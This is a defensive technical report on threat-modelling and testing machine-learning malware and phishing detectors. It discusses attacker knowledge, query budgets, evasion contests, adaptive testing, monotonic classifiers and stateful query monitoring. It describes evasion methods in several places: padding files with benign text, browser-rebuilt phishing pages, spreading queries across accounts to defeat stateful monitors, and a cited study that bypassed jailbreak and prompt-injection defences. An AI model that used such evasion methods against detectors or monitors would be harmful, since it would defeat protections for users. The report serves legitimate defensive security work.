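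The survey covers every kind of AI system, and its averages fit detectors poorly. Almost half the participants (48.1%) said that outsiders could not query their model at all, but a company that receives email from strangers can't stop them from submitting attachments to its detector. It can control only what they learn from doing so. The participants closest to this situation are the 7.4% whose systems accept inputs from outsiders but show them no output.

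The survey also counts both employees and clients of a company as insiders. Skylight's researchers studied Cylance from an installed copy of the product, which any customer could have done. A vendor of such a product could truthfully report that no third party has access to its model, so the 4.1% figure for white-box evasion may be far too low for detectors that run on customers' computers.

The survey also doesn't show how often attackers know the features. Grosse and colleagues asked how secret each system's input encoding was, on a scale from 1 to 100, but discarded the answers because they clustered around 50 in a way that suggested they carried little information. They write that malware detectors keep their feature encodings secret and that this secrecy limits attackers, but they call for more research on how much it limits them and how common it is.

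Grosse's team found that participants who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders less access to their data or models, so training may not reduce that access. The team suggests that a company's business model or the application may matter more. An email company, for example, has to accept attachments from strangers, however much its engineers know about security.

### The source and age of an attacker's knowledge

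Suppose the defender of the attachment detector writes "gray-box: the attacker knows the features". The remedy depends on how the attacker learned them. If the features appeared in a debugging log, the vendor can remove them from the log within a day. If the vendor based its features on a public format such as EMBER, it would have to design new ones, which might take months. If they appear in a patent, the vendor can't take the patent back. The label fits all three cases, so a defender who records nothing else can't tell which remedy applies or how much work it would take.

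ATLAS is more helpful here because it treats searching for published research as a step in the attack. It also suggests countermeasures, including one in an entry republished by PromptRiskDB, which recommends limiting the release of models and related files so that attackers' substitute models are less accurate. That advice suits a model that runs on a server, but a vendor that ships the model inside its product can follow it only by moving the model out of the product.

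An attacker's knowledge can also go out of date. NIST's three levels describe what the attacker knows at one moment, but someone who copied the attachment detector's model in January would no longer know its exact weights in February. If the features stayed the same, as they seem to have done for years in Chrome's filter, the attacker would still know them and would have moved from white-box to gray-box.

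A useful threat model would separately record when the attacker learned the feature list, the weights and the threshold, and when the vendor last changed each one. A defender who omits these dates is likely to overestimate the benefit of retraining. Monthly updates make stolen weights obsolete, but McFadden's Android attackers did just as well with a surrogate trained on apps from the wrong year.

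### Practice the defender never sees

ATLAS covers offline practice better than the other two frameworks. MITRE D3FEND's copy of the ATLAS entry on verifying attacks says such tests may be hard to detect, since the attacker may use an offline copy of the model or very few queries. The entry does not explain how this changes the meaning of the defender's records.

Suppose the company blocks any sender after ten suspicious attachments, and its log shows that nobody has reached the limit for a year. This could equally mean that nobody is studying the detector or that someone tried 10,000 files on a private copy and then emailed the best one.

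Academic work usually measures the difficulty of a black-box attack by the number of queries it needs. Vassilev and colleagues call reducing this number the main challenge for such attacks and report that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000. This measure, too, is of little use for assessing an attacker who ran all thousand trials on a private copy of the detector.

When attackers do have to query the real detector, the count alone is still a poor guide to the cost. NIST's taxonomy usefully separates attacks that rely on scores from those that rely on labels. It leaves out the price of a query, how long the answer takes and the risk of discovery. If each submission has an independent probability $p$ of alerting an analyst, the chance that $n$ submissions alert one at least once is:

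$$P(\text{noticed}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each submission has a 1% chance of being noticed, an attacker who makes 20 submissions has an 18% chance of being noticed at least once, and one who makes 500 has a 99% chance. If nobody examines quarantined files, the chance per submission is close to zero, and making 500 submissions is almost as safe as making 20. Two companies could therefore run the same detector with the same query limit and face very different risks. The threat model would show this difference only if the defender recorded who looks at failed attempts.

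The defender should also record whether an answer describes the learned model alone or, as with Gmail, the whole mail system.

### Gaps between the model and everything around it

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the damage from an attack may depend on the infrastructure around a model as well as on the model. But they limit their report to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. This division is sensible for writing taxonomies, but some attacks fit neither category.

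A defender who used STRIDE to look for intrusions could easily have missed the attack on Gmail's file-type model, because the malicious PDF did not break into any part of the system. A defender who used NIST's taxonomy but considered only the malware-detection model would also have missed it, because the PDF did not have to fool that model. NIST's categories do fit the attack once the defender lists the file-type model as a separate target. STRIDE's diagram of parts and data flows is a good way to make that list, which is a reason to use the two together.

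### What each change costs the attacker

In NIST's taxonomy, an attacker either controls the testing data or does not. Vassilev and colleagues do point out that evasive inputs in cybersecurity must respect constraints, for instance that a program still has to run. But some permitted changes cost almost nothing and others cost a great deal. If $c_j$ is the price of changing feature $j$, and $\delta_j$ is the size of the change, the cheapest evasion is:

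$$\min_{\delta} \sum_j c_j\,|\delta_j| \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{score}(x+\delta) < \text{threshold}$$

In the toy example from the start of the report, the original malware scored 4.5 and had to get below 2. Suppose that adding the vendor's text costs $1, unpacking the program costs $50 in labour and getting a signing certificate costs $300. Adding the text was enough, so the cheapest evasion costs $1. If the defender removes the text from the detector's formula, the attacker has to unpack and sign the program, which costs $350. Evasion becomes 350 times as expensive, but the entries in NIST's taxonomy stay the same because the attacker still knows every weight and controls the same file.

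A defence that ignores how much effort an attacker needs to change each feature can also favour the wrong features. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues choose features for their small models by a "resilience" score, which adds how much the original model's accuracy falls when they shuffle a feature's values to how little it changes when they add small random noise. The vendor text could score highly on both measures. The toy model relies on it heavily, and noise of 0.1 would move the model's score by only 0.3, which would seldom change a verdict. An attacker would instead add the text and move the model's score by 3, and the resilience score doesn't account for the effort this takes.

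### Attackers who share what they learn

Threat models usually describe a single attacker, whose skill and budget limit the attack. This fits spy agencies better than criminals, who can buy attacks they can't make. The ATLAS entry on verifying attacks covers the case where an attacker tests an attack once and then uses it on many devices running copies of the same model, but not the case where many attackers use the same attack.

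Suppose it costs $50,000 to reverse-engineer the attachment detector and find a reliable way past it, and a typical criminal would earn $1,000 from using the method. No such criminal would do the work alone. But someone could do it once and sell the result to 100 of them for $600 each, leaving the seller with a profit of $10,000 and each buyer with $400. A defender who assumed that attackers spend no more than they expect to earn from using the method themselves would have ruled out this attack.

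The defender has to estimate the skill and budget of the most capable person who might sell or publish a method of evading the detector, and separately estimate how many people might use it.

### Why the frameworks are short

The maintainers of these frameworks could fairly reply that they never meant to supply a finished threat model. Vassilev and colleagues call their terminology a "starting point" and decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on how it uses the system. They say they want to establish a common vocabulary, so that a bank and a university mean the same thing by "evasion". A catalogue covering every detector in detail would be out of date before anyone finished it.

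Longer lists are also harder to use. Engineers with little security training can remember STRIDE's six threats and get through them in a meeting. Filling the gaps described above would add seven more questions: the source of the attacker's knowledge, its age, offline practice, queries and feedback, the pipeline, the effort each change takes, and sharing. If each had three possible answers, a defender could describe $3^7 = 2{,}187$ attackers. Nobody could test a detector against them all, and a team asked to answer so many questions might do it carelessly or not at all.

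This is a good argument against adding all seven questions to a general catalogue, where most of them would not apply to most systems. It is much weaker for the owner of a single detector, who needs to describe only a few likely attackers and already knows many of the answers. It also does not excuse researchers and vendors who report only that a detector withstood a "black-box" attack, since they can state in one sentence what the attacker knew about the features, what the detector returned and how many queries the attacker made.

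## Tests that reflect an attacker who has studied the detector

A defender who has described a likely attacker can give a tester the knowledge that attacker would have and let the tester try again after each failure. Most published tests of security products do neither. The testers prepare attacks in advance, run them against every product and do not rework the ones that fail. A good result in such a test is useful, but it is weak evidence of how the product would perform against an attacker who adapts.

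### Samples and attacks prepared in advance

The simplest antivirus test runs each product on the same collection of malicious and harmless files and counts the mistakes. This is a fair way to compare products on malware already in circulation, which is most of what customers encounter. But nobody has altered the files to get past the product under test. The toy detector from the start of the report would catch all of 1,000 malicious programs that are packed and unsigned and use the network, but it would miss all of them once the attackers had added the vendor's text.

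A fixed test can also mislead if it includes only the best-known form of an attack. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) describes data from Picus Labs, part of a company that sells attack simulations. In companies' live systems, security products blocked the password-stealing tool Mimikatz 94% of the time when it collected passwords in the usual way, but 17% and 3% of the time when it used two less familiar methods.

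Some laboratories test products against whole break-ins instead of single files. The Austrian testing company AV-Comparatives ran 14 business products through 50 attack scenarios, each going from a phishing email to the theft of data (*Toughest Test Yet*, 2026). Eleven products reached the 92% needed for certification. AV-Comparatives built its own attack tools with the help of AI, so the products could not rely on recognising old files. Its announcement does not mention any attempt to change an attack that a product had stopped.

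The ATT&CK Evaluations, which MITRE has run since 2018, are the best documented tests of this kind. ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of intruders' techniques. MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview* explains that the testers choose a real threat, write a step-by-step plan of the attack and carry it out against each product. They perform some techniques in several ways because real intruders do, but they fix these variations in the plan beforehand.

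MITRE (2025) published the latest results of its ATT&CK Enterprise evaluations in December 2025. The testers imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that breaks into cloud services, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. Eleven vendors took part, and MITRE doesn't rank them. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) notes that several vendors have boasted of 100% detection.

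*EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, used a stricter count. It included only alerts that explained what the intruder was doing and appeared before the vendor had changed any settings. Three products detected 89 or 90 of the 90 steps without a false alarm, but the median was 33 and the lowest was 10. One product detected none of the 62 steps in the Scattered Spider attack and 23 of the 28 in the other.

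IT-Administrator calls MITRE's evaluation an open-book test. MITRE names the group months in advance, so vendors can prepare their products. They can also adjust them during the test, but MITRE marks any detection that follows an adjustment. MITRE's technical lead, Lex Crumpton, said in an interview that MITRE republished that vendors see a scope document but don't know which techniques the testers will choose. The two accounts can both be true because a vendor can prepare for every technique on a list without knowing which ones will be used.

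In this test, the vendor is allowed to adapt to the attack, but the attacker isn't allowed to adapt to the product. An intruder who has studied the product has the opposite advantage. A good result shows that the product can detect one group's documented methods after the vendor has prepared for them. It doesn't show how well the product would detect an intruder who changed a step after each alert.

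MITRE's evaluations measure false alarms better than many academic studies do. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, one of the 2025 tests consisted entirely of harmless activity, and three products blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another test because it was too hard to distinguish legitimate administrators' work from an attack.

Vendors also choose whether to take part. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that the number fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round. CrowdStrike, Sophos and others have since joined PIVOT, a new programme from SE Labs, the company that tested Cylance's repair. SE Labs expects to publish its results in January 2027. Its testers impersonate known groups and record how far each attack gets. This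 is more informative than a count of alerts, but an attack modelled on a known group still differs from one designed around a particular product.

### Contests in which the attackers try again

The two evasion contests described earlier were part of the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC). Its attackers could change their inputs after each failed attempt.

In the 2021 phishing track, each of the ten pages earned a point for every model that scored it below 0.1. There were seven models, so the maximum was 70, and ties went to the entrant who had used the fewest queries. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) explains that the organisers used seven models because they expected any given trick to work either on all the pages or on none, which would have made a dull contest. They limited the range of certain features in the second model, so that nobody could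 fool it by pushing those features to extreme values, and limited more features in each later model.

Four of the nine entrants scored 70. The organisers' own testers needed about 5,000 queries to reach that score, even though they knew something about the system's internals. The three best outsiders each needed at most 608. If a vendor's staff fail to beat their own detector within a thousand queries, the vendor therefore has little reason to assume that nobody else could.

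Making many queries without a good idea achieved very little. The last-place entrant made 110,222 queries and scored 3 points, while another entrant scored 36 points with 129 queries.

The first- and third-placed entrants both exploited the difference between a page's source code, which the models examined, and the finished page a visitor sees. They stored the phishing page in a form the models could not interpret, had the browser rebuild it, and surrounded it with harmless-looking material. Neither entrant needed to know the models' weights. Retraining the models on pages with slightly altered features would probably not have stopped these attacks, but a detector that examined the page after the browser had built it might have.

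The contest was easier for attackers than most real services are, because it returned exact scores and allowed unlimited queries. But it was stricter in requiring an altered page to produce exactly the same screenshot as the original. The third-placed entrant had to abandon his first method, which a real phisher could have used, because it slightly changed how the page appeared.

MLSEC also had a track for defenders, which a team from the Technical University of Braunschweig won in 2020. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes their detector, which combined several kinds of model with a component that tracked earlier queries to detect someone submitting one altered version after another. Such a component helps against the patient label-only attacker in the Android experiment, but not against someone who practises on a private copy.

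Building a detector seems to be good preparation for attacking one. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* mentions two attackers who had also entered their own detector, which was the second one they evaded. The organisers advised future contestants to enter both tracks. Mosquera reports in *amsqr at MLSEC-2021* that he came second in both in 2021. A company looking for testers could include people who have built a similar detector.

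### Malware that antivirus products had missed

Contests are expensive to run, so researchers also want a fixed dataset that is harder than usual. *EMBER2024*, which CrowdStrike worked on and described in a post, was partly a response to the first EMBER being too easy. The model released with the first version separated malicious from benign files so well that researchers had almost no room to show an improvement.

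*EMBER2024* collected files over 64 weeks, from September 2023 to December 2024, soon after they were first submitted to VirusTotal. It recorded the verdicts of about 70 antivirus products and checked them again at least 90 days later. It labelled a file malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it at the second check, and benign if none did. The training set contains files from the first 52 weeks, and the test set contains files from the last 12.

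A separate "challenge" set contains 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal flagged at first. When the files were scanned again at least 30 days later, enough products flagged them to label them malicious.

On the ordinary test set, the released model caught 94.48% of malware while flagging 1% of benign files. For the challenge set, the paper gives the area under the precision–recall curve instead of a detection rate. This is roughly the average share of flagged files that are malicious as the threshold falls from strict to lenient, and a perfect model scores 1. The released model scored 0.9971 on the ordinary test set and 0.5722 on the challenge set.

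Part of this drop comes from class imbalance rather than evasion, but the imbalance can't be the main cause. The ordinary test set has equal numbers of malicious and benign files, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The challenge test combines 6,315 malicious files with 303,000 benign ones, so random guessing would score only about 0.02. Yet the model scored 0.8992 on another test with an even smaller share of malware, which combined the same benign files with 2,709 files from malware families it had never seen.

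Another measure, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the mix of files. The model put such pairs in the wrong order 4.6% of the time with challenge files and 0.3% or 0.5% of the time with ordinary ones (the paper gives both figures). These errors were therefore about nine to fifteen times as common on the challenge set.

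These files are a better test than ordinary malware, but they are still a fixed collection. They got past the products on VirusTotal in 2023 and 2024, perhaps by luck, and their writers did not alter them to beat the EMBER model. The collection also lacks the most successful malware, because its makers would have labelled a file benign if it continued to evade every product.

The challenge files also come from all 64 weeks, so many are as old as the training data. The makers removed near-copies of each file from the training set only if they dated from the same week as that file. The training set may therefore still contain near-copies of some challenge files from other weeks, which would make those challenge files easier to detect.

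### A vendor that attacks its own models

Vendors can avoid the limits of a fixed collection by making evasive samples themselves. CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) describes a system that can produce millions of altered malicious files. Each file format has its own set of generators, which make changes such as adding large amounts of random English text or pieces of clean code. CrowdStrike says the results are working programs that it can run on computers protected by its own product.

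The company says that adding these files to the training data in several steps raised the detection rate from 80% to 90% without raising the false-alarm rate. It also claims a 19% increase in the malware that its models still detected with high confidence.

These are a vendor's claims about its own product. CrowdStrike describes the 80% and 90% figures as experimental results on a selected part of its data, and it doesn't give the number of files or the false-alarm rate. It also doesn't say whether the test files came from generators that the model had never trained against. If the model had trained against the same generators, it may have learned to recognise patterns specific to them. This omission matters most, because REPLICANT's success rate rose from about 9% to 91% when the attacker could use changes that were missing from the defender's training.

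The approach is still sound because a vendor has the full model, can make as many attempts as it likes and can check that every altered file works, which few outside testers can do. The test would be more convincing if the vendor kept some kinds of alteration out of training and let someone else design them.

### What makes a test adaptive

An adaptive tester learns how a defence works and designs the attack around it. Suppose the toy detector's owner responds to the vendor-text trick by discarding text in parts of the file that the program never reads. If a tester resubmits the old evasive file, its score returns to 4.5, the detector flags it, and the repair appears to work. An adaptive tester would find out what the repair does, put the text in a part that the program reads, and bring the score back down to 1.5.

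Reusing old attacks in this way is a common mistake. Another is to run a general-purpose attack with its standard settings and little computing time, then conclude from its failure that the detector is robust. The PDF detector that Šrndić and Laskov first thought robust had been tested only against an attack suited to a different kind of model. Language-model researchers have repeated both mistakes. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

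Some checks can reveal a weak attack before anyone trusts its result:

- Give the attack ten times as many attempts. If its success rate is still rising, the first budget was too small to show what the attack can do.
- Give the tester more knowledge. An attacker with the full model can always ignore it and use the label-only method, so a lower success rate with the full model means that the tester used it badly.
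- Remove every limit on the changes, including the requirement that the file stay malicious. The tester can now submit an ordinary harmless file, and success should be close to 100%. If it isn't, there is a fault in the test software.

The main argument against adaptive tests is that their results depend heavily on the tester. If two products face different attacks, the one that did better may only have faced a weaker attack. A buyer comparing ten products therefore needs a fixed test. A vendor deciding whether a repair works has less need to compare products and should pay for the adaptive test.

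### A test ladder

A defender who isn't sure what attackers know can test at several levels of attacker knowledge. *The Attacker Moves Second* uses three, in which the attacker sees only the final output, sees scores as well, or has the whole model. Tests of a detector need a fourth, for an attacker who knows the feature set but not the weights. Each level in the table below includes the knowledge from the levels above it.

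| Rung | What the tester receives | Budget | A matching case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | "Malicious" or "benign" for each submission | Results after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 submissions per file | A customer of a private scanning service |
| Scores | The exact score as well | The same | Pearce and Landers with Proofpoint's headers |
| Known feature set | The feature list, and similar data for training a surrogate | The same, with unlimited practice on the surrogate | The attacker who knew Chrome's rules but not their weights |
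| Full model | The weights, the threshold and the design of every defence | Computing time offline, then one submission per file to the real product | Skylight with Cylance |

The order is a simplification. REPLICANT's best-informed label-only attacker knew the features but never saw the target's scores, and a defender who expects such an attacker should test that combination too. The numbers of submissions are convenient steps, and reporting results at several of them lets readers find the one closest to their own query limit.

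Before running a test that limits what the attacker knows, the tester should check that real attackers can't get the missing information. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, drew on tests of Microsoft's systems and reported that ordinary access controls were still the most important protection for machine learning. If outsiders can read the detector's scores in a log, a test that gives the attacker only its labels assumes less knowledge than a real attacker can learn.

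The same conditions should apply on every rung. The first is that an altered sample counts as an evasion only if it still does harm. The tester can check this on a machine without the product, as the attackers Sophos discovered did.

The tester should fix the threshold before the attack begins, at a false-positive rate the company could tolerate in daily use. Otherwise the defender can improve the result by flagging more files, including benign ones. Measuring a low rate precisely takes many benign files. If a detector raises ten false alarms on 10,000 benign files, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. At the same measured rate, the 303,000 benign files in EMBER2024's test set would narrow that range to within about a tenth of the estimate.

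It also helps to run some harmless files through the attacker's software. If the software leaves a recognisable mark on every file it processes, a detector can catch the attack files by learning that mark. That detector would also flag the harmless files, and a real attacker could evade it by using different software.

The detector should also be trained on earlier files and tested on malware from a later period, as the Android detectors were and as EMBER2024's ordinary test set allows. A random split would let the model learn from malware newer than some of the test files, making it look better than it is.

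Finally, the defender should hold whole kinds of change out of training, rather than individual files. Suppose a generator adds clean code to 1,000 programs, and the defender trains on 800 of them and tests on the other 200. The test files then contain changes made by the same method as those in the training files, perhaps with the same pieces of code. For a stricter test, the defender could train on files with added code and test on files that the attacker had altered in some other way.

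### What to report

A test report should give the number of attempts and successes on each rung, the number of submissions each success took, and the number of files that broke. If a tester alters 100 files and breaks 30 of them, and the detector catches 50 of the working files and misses the other 20, the success rate is 20% of all the files or 29% of the working ones. Either figure is reasonable, but readers can't compare it with the result of another test unless they know which one it is.

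The report should also give the false-positive rate, the number of benign files used to measure it, and the dates of the training and test data. It should list the changes the tester could make, separating those held out of training, and state whether the tester attacked the model alone or the whole product. An estimate of the tester's working hours would also help, because the MLSEC results show that the number of queries is a poor measure of effort.

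### What a hundred failed attempts are worth

Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts with one attack and none succeeds. The true success rate might still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ that brings this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

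If all 100 attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is 2.95%. An attack that worked 3% of the time would still fail 100 times in a row in almost one test out of twenty.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper 95% bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A bound of 3% may not be low enough. If the attack worked 2.95% of the time and attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

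The calculation also assumes that the tester's attempts were independent, and they often aren't. A tester might make ten versions of each of ten malicious programs. If the detector treats all versions of a program alike, these count as only ten attempts, and the bound is 26%. The same problem arises if, as the MLSEC organisers expected, a trick works on every page or none. Testing a hundred files altered with one trick provides good evidence about that trick but almost none about other tricks.

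The bound applies only to the attack the tester used, on files like those in the test. The detector could stop all 100 attempts and still miss every file altered in some other way. More failed attempts with the same attack would lower the bound without making other attacks less likely to work, so after a few hundred of them a tester would usually learn more by trying a different method.

The bound also applies only to the version of the detector that the tester attacked. After each update, the vendor can quickly resubmit the evasive files from earlier tests to find out whether an old weakness has returned. Finding new weaknesses requires a new attack on the updated version.

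## A threat model for one detector, worked through

A full threat model for the attachment detector used to compare STRIDE, NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS requires a few more details. Suppose its vendor sells it as a service. A plug-in on each customer's mail server measures every program that arrives as an attachment and sends the measurements to the vendor's servers, which compute a score with the toy detector's formula and return a verdict. Some customers, such as power stations, can't send data outside, so the vendor sells them an offline edition that contains the whole model.

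The scanner and all the figures for its costs, traffic and attackers are invented, and the figures are marked as invented where they appear. A defender can repeat the five steps for a real product using real figures.

### Step 1: list what outsiders can get

| What is exposed | What an attacker learns from it | What the vendor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in code | The four features, but not their weights | Measure files on its own servers, which means collecting whole attachments |
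| Offline edition | The weights and the threshold | Check buyers, and give this edition a different model |
| Early model, released for researchers | A ready-made surrogate | Train the current model separately |
| Scores in the administrators' log | How close each file came to passing | Show only the verdict |
| Patent | That the score is a weighted sum | Nothing |
| Free trial licence | The plug-in, the log and a mailbox to test against | Check applicants, and hide scores from trial accounts |

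The trial licence is the most urgent problem because it gives a stranger everything a customer has, including the open log, from which they could work out every weight in the toy formula. Hiding the scores from trial accounts is easy and should come first. An attacker with a trial licence would then still know the features but see only labels.

The vendor should also note when it last changed each item, since stolen weights go out of date much sooner than a patent does.

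### Step 2: put a price on each feature

The defender now asks how hard it would be to change each feature in the attacker's favour without breaking the malware. The example is the packed, unsigned password stealer that scored 4.5 against a threshold of 2.

| Feature | Weight | Change that lowers the score | Cost (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed | +2 | Unpack the program | $50 |
| Unsigned | +1.5 | Sign it with a certificate | $300 |
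| Network | +1 | Remove the network use | Impossible, because the program has to send the passwords |
| Vendor text | −3 | Add the text | $1 |

The vendor text is the obvious weakness. If the vendor removes it from the formula, all the remaining weights are positive, so padding the program with harmless content no longer helps the attacker, as with MalSets. A classifier whose score never falls as its features increase is called monotonic.

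There is one exception in the table. A signature is also something the attacker adds to the file, and it switches "unsigned" from 1 to 0. Positive weights are therefore not enough. The features themselves must also never fall when the attacker makes a permitted change. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state both conditions. If $P \preceq P'$ means that the attacker can turn program $P$ into $P'$, then:

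$$P \preceq P' \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(P) \le \varphi(P') \;\Rightarrow\; f(\varphi(P)) \le f(\varphi(P'))$$

The first arrow is a condition on the features $\varphi$, and the second on the model $f$ that computes the score. When both hold, no permitted change can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one, regardless of how large the change is or how much the attacker knows.

Many common features fail the first condition. Suppose a detector measures what share of a file's bytes have a certain value, and 100 of a program's 1,000 bytes have it. If the attacker adds 1,000 bytes with other values, the share falls from 10% to 5%, whereas a count would stay at 100. EMBER's byte histogram has this weakness.

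Gimenez and colleagues tested how much each condition matters. They chose 40 features that are hard to lower without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections in the file, and compared them with the thousands in EMBER. They then ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs that each model had detected. "Ranking" in the table is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one.

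| Model | Features | Ranking | Programs that no attack got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Boosted trees, monotonic | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Boosted trees | 40 chosen features | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Boosted trees, monotonic | 40 chosen features | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen features | 94.6% | 98.5% |

Making the model monotonic without changing the features reduced accuracy and brought no benefit. Most of the improvement came from choosing better features. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest, which let only three of the 200 programs through and ranked files far better than the monotonic trees.

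That is a sensible choice against those eight attacks, each of which had one minute per file. But the 98.5% is a test result, and an attacker with more time might do better. The 100% follows from a proof, so it also covers attacks nobody has tried, provided the defender has listed the attacker's possible changes correctly. A malware author with the source code can make changes that a criminal who bought the finished program can't, so the guarantee is weaker against the author.

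Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic model on suitably transformed features. Their system, ERDALT, tries to learn the transformation from examples of evasion. For example, if an attacker replaces a call to one Windows function with a call to an equivalent one, the first function's count falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1. Their sum stays the same, so it is a safe feature even though neither count is. ERDALT scored 93.0% for ranking and resisted the attacks on 96.0% of the programs. It learned from 1,033 evasive examples, and its guarantee covers only the kinds of change those examples contain.

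#### The price of never counting good evidence

The accuracy a monotonic detector loses by ignoring harmless features varies widely. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports about 99% accuracy for monotonic models on a small collection of PDFs, but cites a 62% detection rate for an earlier monotonic model on more than 1.1 million programs.

Herzog and colleagues measured the effect of the monotonic constraint on detection more directly, by testing the Android detector MalSets with and without it. The constraint lowered the F1 score from 48.1% to 38.4%, or by about a fifth. MalSets still beat 10 of the 12 existing detectors in the comparison. Three older designs lost between 23% and 65% of their F1 scores when Herzog's team made them monotonic.

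Part of the loss is unavoidable for a given feature set. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotonic detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score. This affected 32% of the malware with the usual list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when every text feature in the apps was included, so a richer feature set reduces this loss.

Herzog's team also measured what happens when a white-box attacker alters every malicious app and analysts label some of the altered apps each month. The F1 score of the unconstrained version fell to 36.7%, or to 30.3% if the attacker kept altering each app after it first passed. MalSets stayed at 38.4%. Linear interpolation between these results suggests that the constraint improves the F1 score only once the share of malware that attackers alter passes a threshold somewhere between 55% and 85%. This rough estimate treats a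 missed targeted attack as no worse than any other missed file. A defender who expects targeted attacks to do much more damage should accept the constraint at a far lower share.

Applying the constraint to only part of a model can be the worst choice. When Herzog's team restricted only the last layer of one neural network to positive weights, its F1 score fell from 37.5% to 17.5%, and every app in the white-box attack still evaded detection.

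Monotonic models are particularly well suited to detectors that read a log of what a program does as it runs, as in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018). The log only gets longer, so a program can't lower its score by following a malicious action with a hundred harmless ones.

The scanner and the figures in this paragraph are invented. Dropping the vendor text raises the cost of the cheapest evasion from $1 to $350, but it also causes more false alarms. Suppose 50 harmless attachments a day are unsigned, use the network and had passed only because of the text. If 40 of them are well-known programs, the vendor can allow those by their exact SHA-256 hashes, which leaves ten new false alarms a day. An attacker who changes one byte of an allowed program gets a different hash, so this list is much harder to exploit than Cylance's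 list of similar-looking families.

### Step 3: set a query budget and ask who would notice

The number of test submissions an attacker can make depends on how quickly the vendor closes suspicious accounts, as well as on any daily limit. Suppose the vendor allows 200 test submissions a day, has a 10% chance of noticing each one and closing the account, and charges $20 for a new trial account (all figures in this example are invented). An account then lasts ten submissions on average, so each submission costs about $2, and an attacker willing to spend $1,000 can make around 500. The daily limit hardly matters here, and the vendor would do more good by making accounts harder to open or by recognising when several belong to the same person.

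#### Looking for series of similar files

An attacker who searches by trial and error submits many versions of one file. Stateful detection looks for such a series by storing earlier submissions. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a system that saves each user's recent queries and measures the average distance from each new query to its nearest neighbours among them. An unusually small distance suggests a series. The designers set the alarm threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the training data if submitted in random order.

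This fails if the attacker spreads the series over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) points this out and adds that the earlier system catches only a small share of an attack's queries, because it clears its memory after each alarm. Blacklight compares queries from all users, using hashes of small pieces of each input to save time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that such defences cut the success of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

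Attackers then learned to make their queries look less alike, and the title of *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) fairly describes the result. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, evaded Blacklight by exploiting the difference between the real similarity of queries and Blacklight's quick approximation of it. They propose also checking how the model's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, so the scores follow a pattern, whereas similar frames from a security camera should show no such dependence.

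Lee and colleagues report catching up to 100% of attack sequences with at most 6% false alarms, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier method. They tested images, but the idea suits the scanner. A newsletter attachment sent to 1,000 people gets the same score 1,000 times, while the toy attacker's five versions scored 4.5, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 1.5. The vendor can run this check even if it hides the scores from everyone else. A 6% false-alarm rate would still be too high for daily use. If the vendor checked 1,000 harmless series a day (an invented figure), it would have 60 false alarms to investigate.

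#### Monitoring built for malware

Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, found that the earlier defences worked poorly for malware because an attacker can add any number of useless features to make two versions of a program look different. Their system therefore combines several signs, including the distance between programs. As an invented example, suppose two ordinary programs differ in 40 features on average and a new submission differs from an earlier one in only four. That distance is 90% below normal, which is suspicious. If the attacker adds 36 irrelevant features to the new version, the distance returns to 40 and the warning disappears.

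But both versions still contain the features that make the malware work, so MalProtect also counts how many features two submissions share. Other signs of an attack include an unusually large number of features and a combination of features unlike any in the training data. A small model combines these signs. If it predicts that an attack is under way, the system returns "malicious" regardless of the detector's output, and the attacker sees only another failed attempt.

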